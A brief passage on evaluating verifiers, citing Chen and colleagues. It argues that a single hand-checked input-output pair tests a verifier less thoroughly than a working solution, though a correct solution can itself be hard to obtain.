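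For some tasks, even one correct solution is hard to get. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that finding one may be the problem the developer wants the model to solve. A single input-output pair checked by hand may be easier to get, but it tests much less of the verifier than a working solution does.
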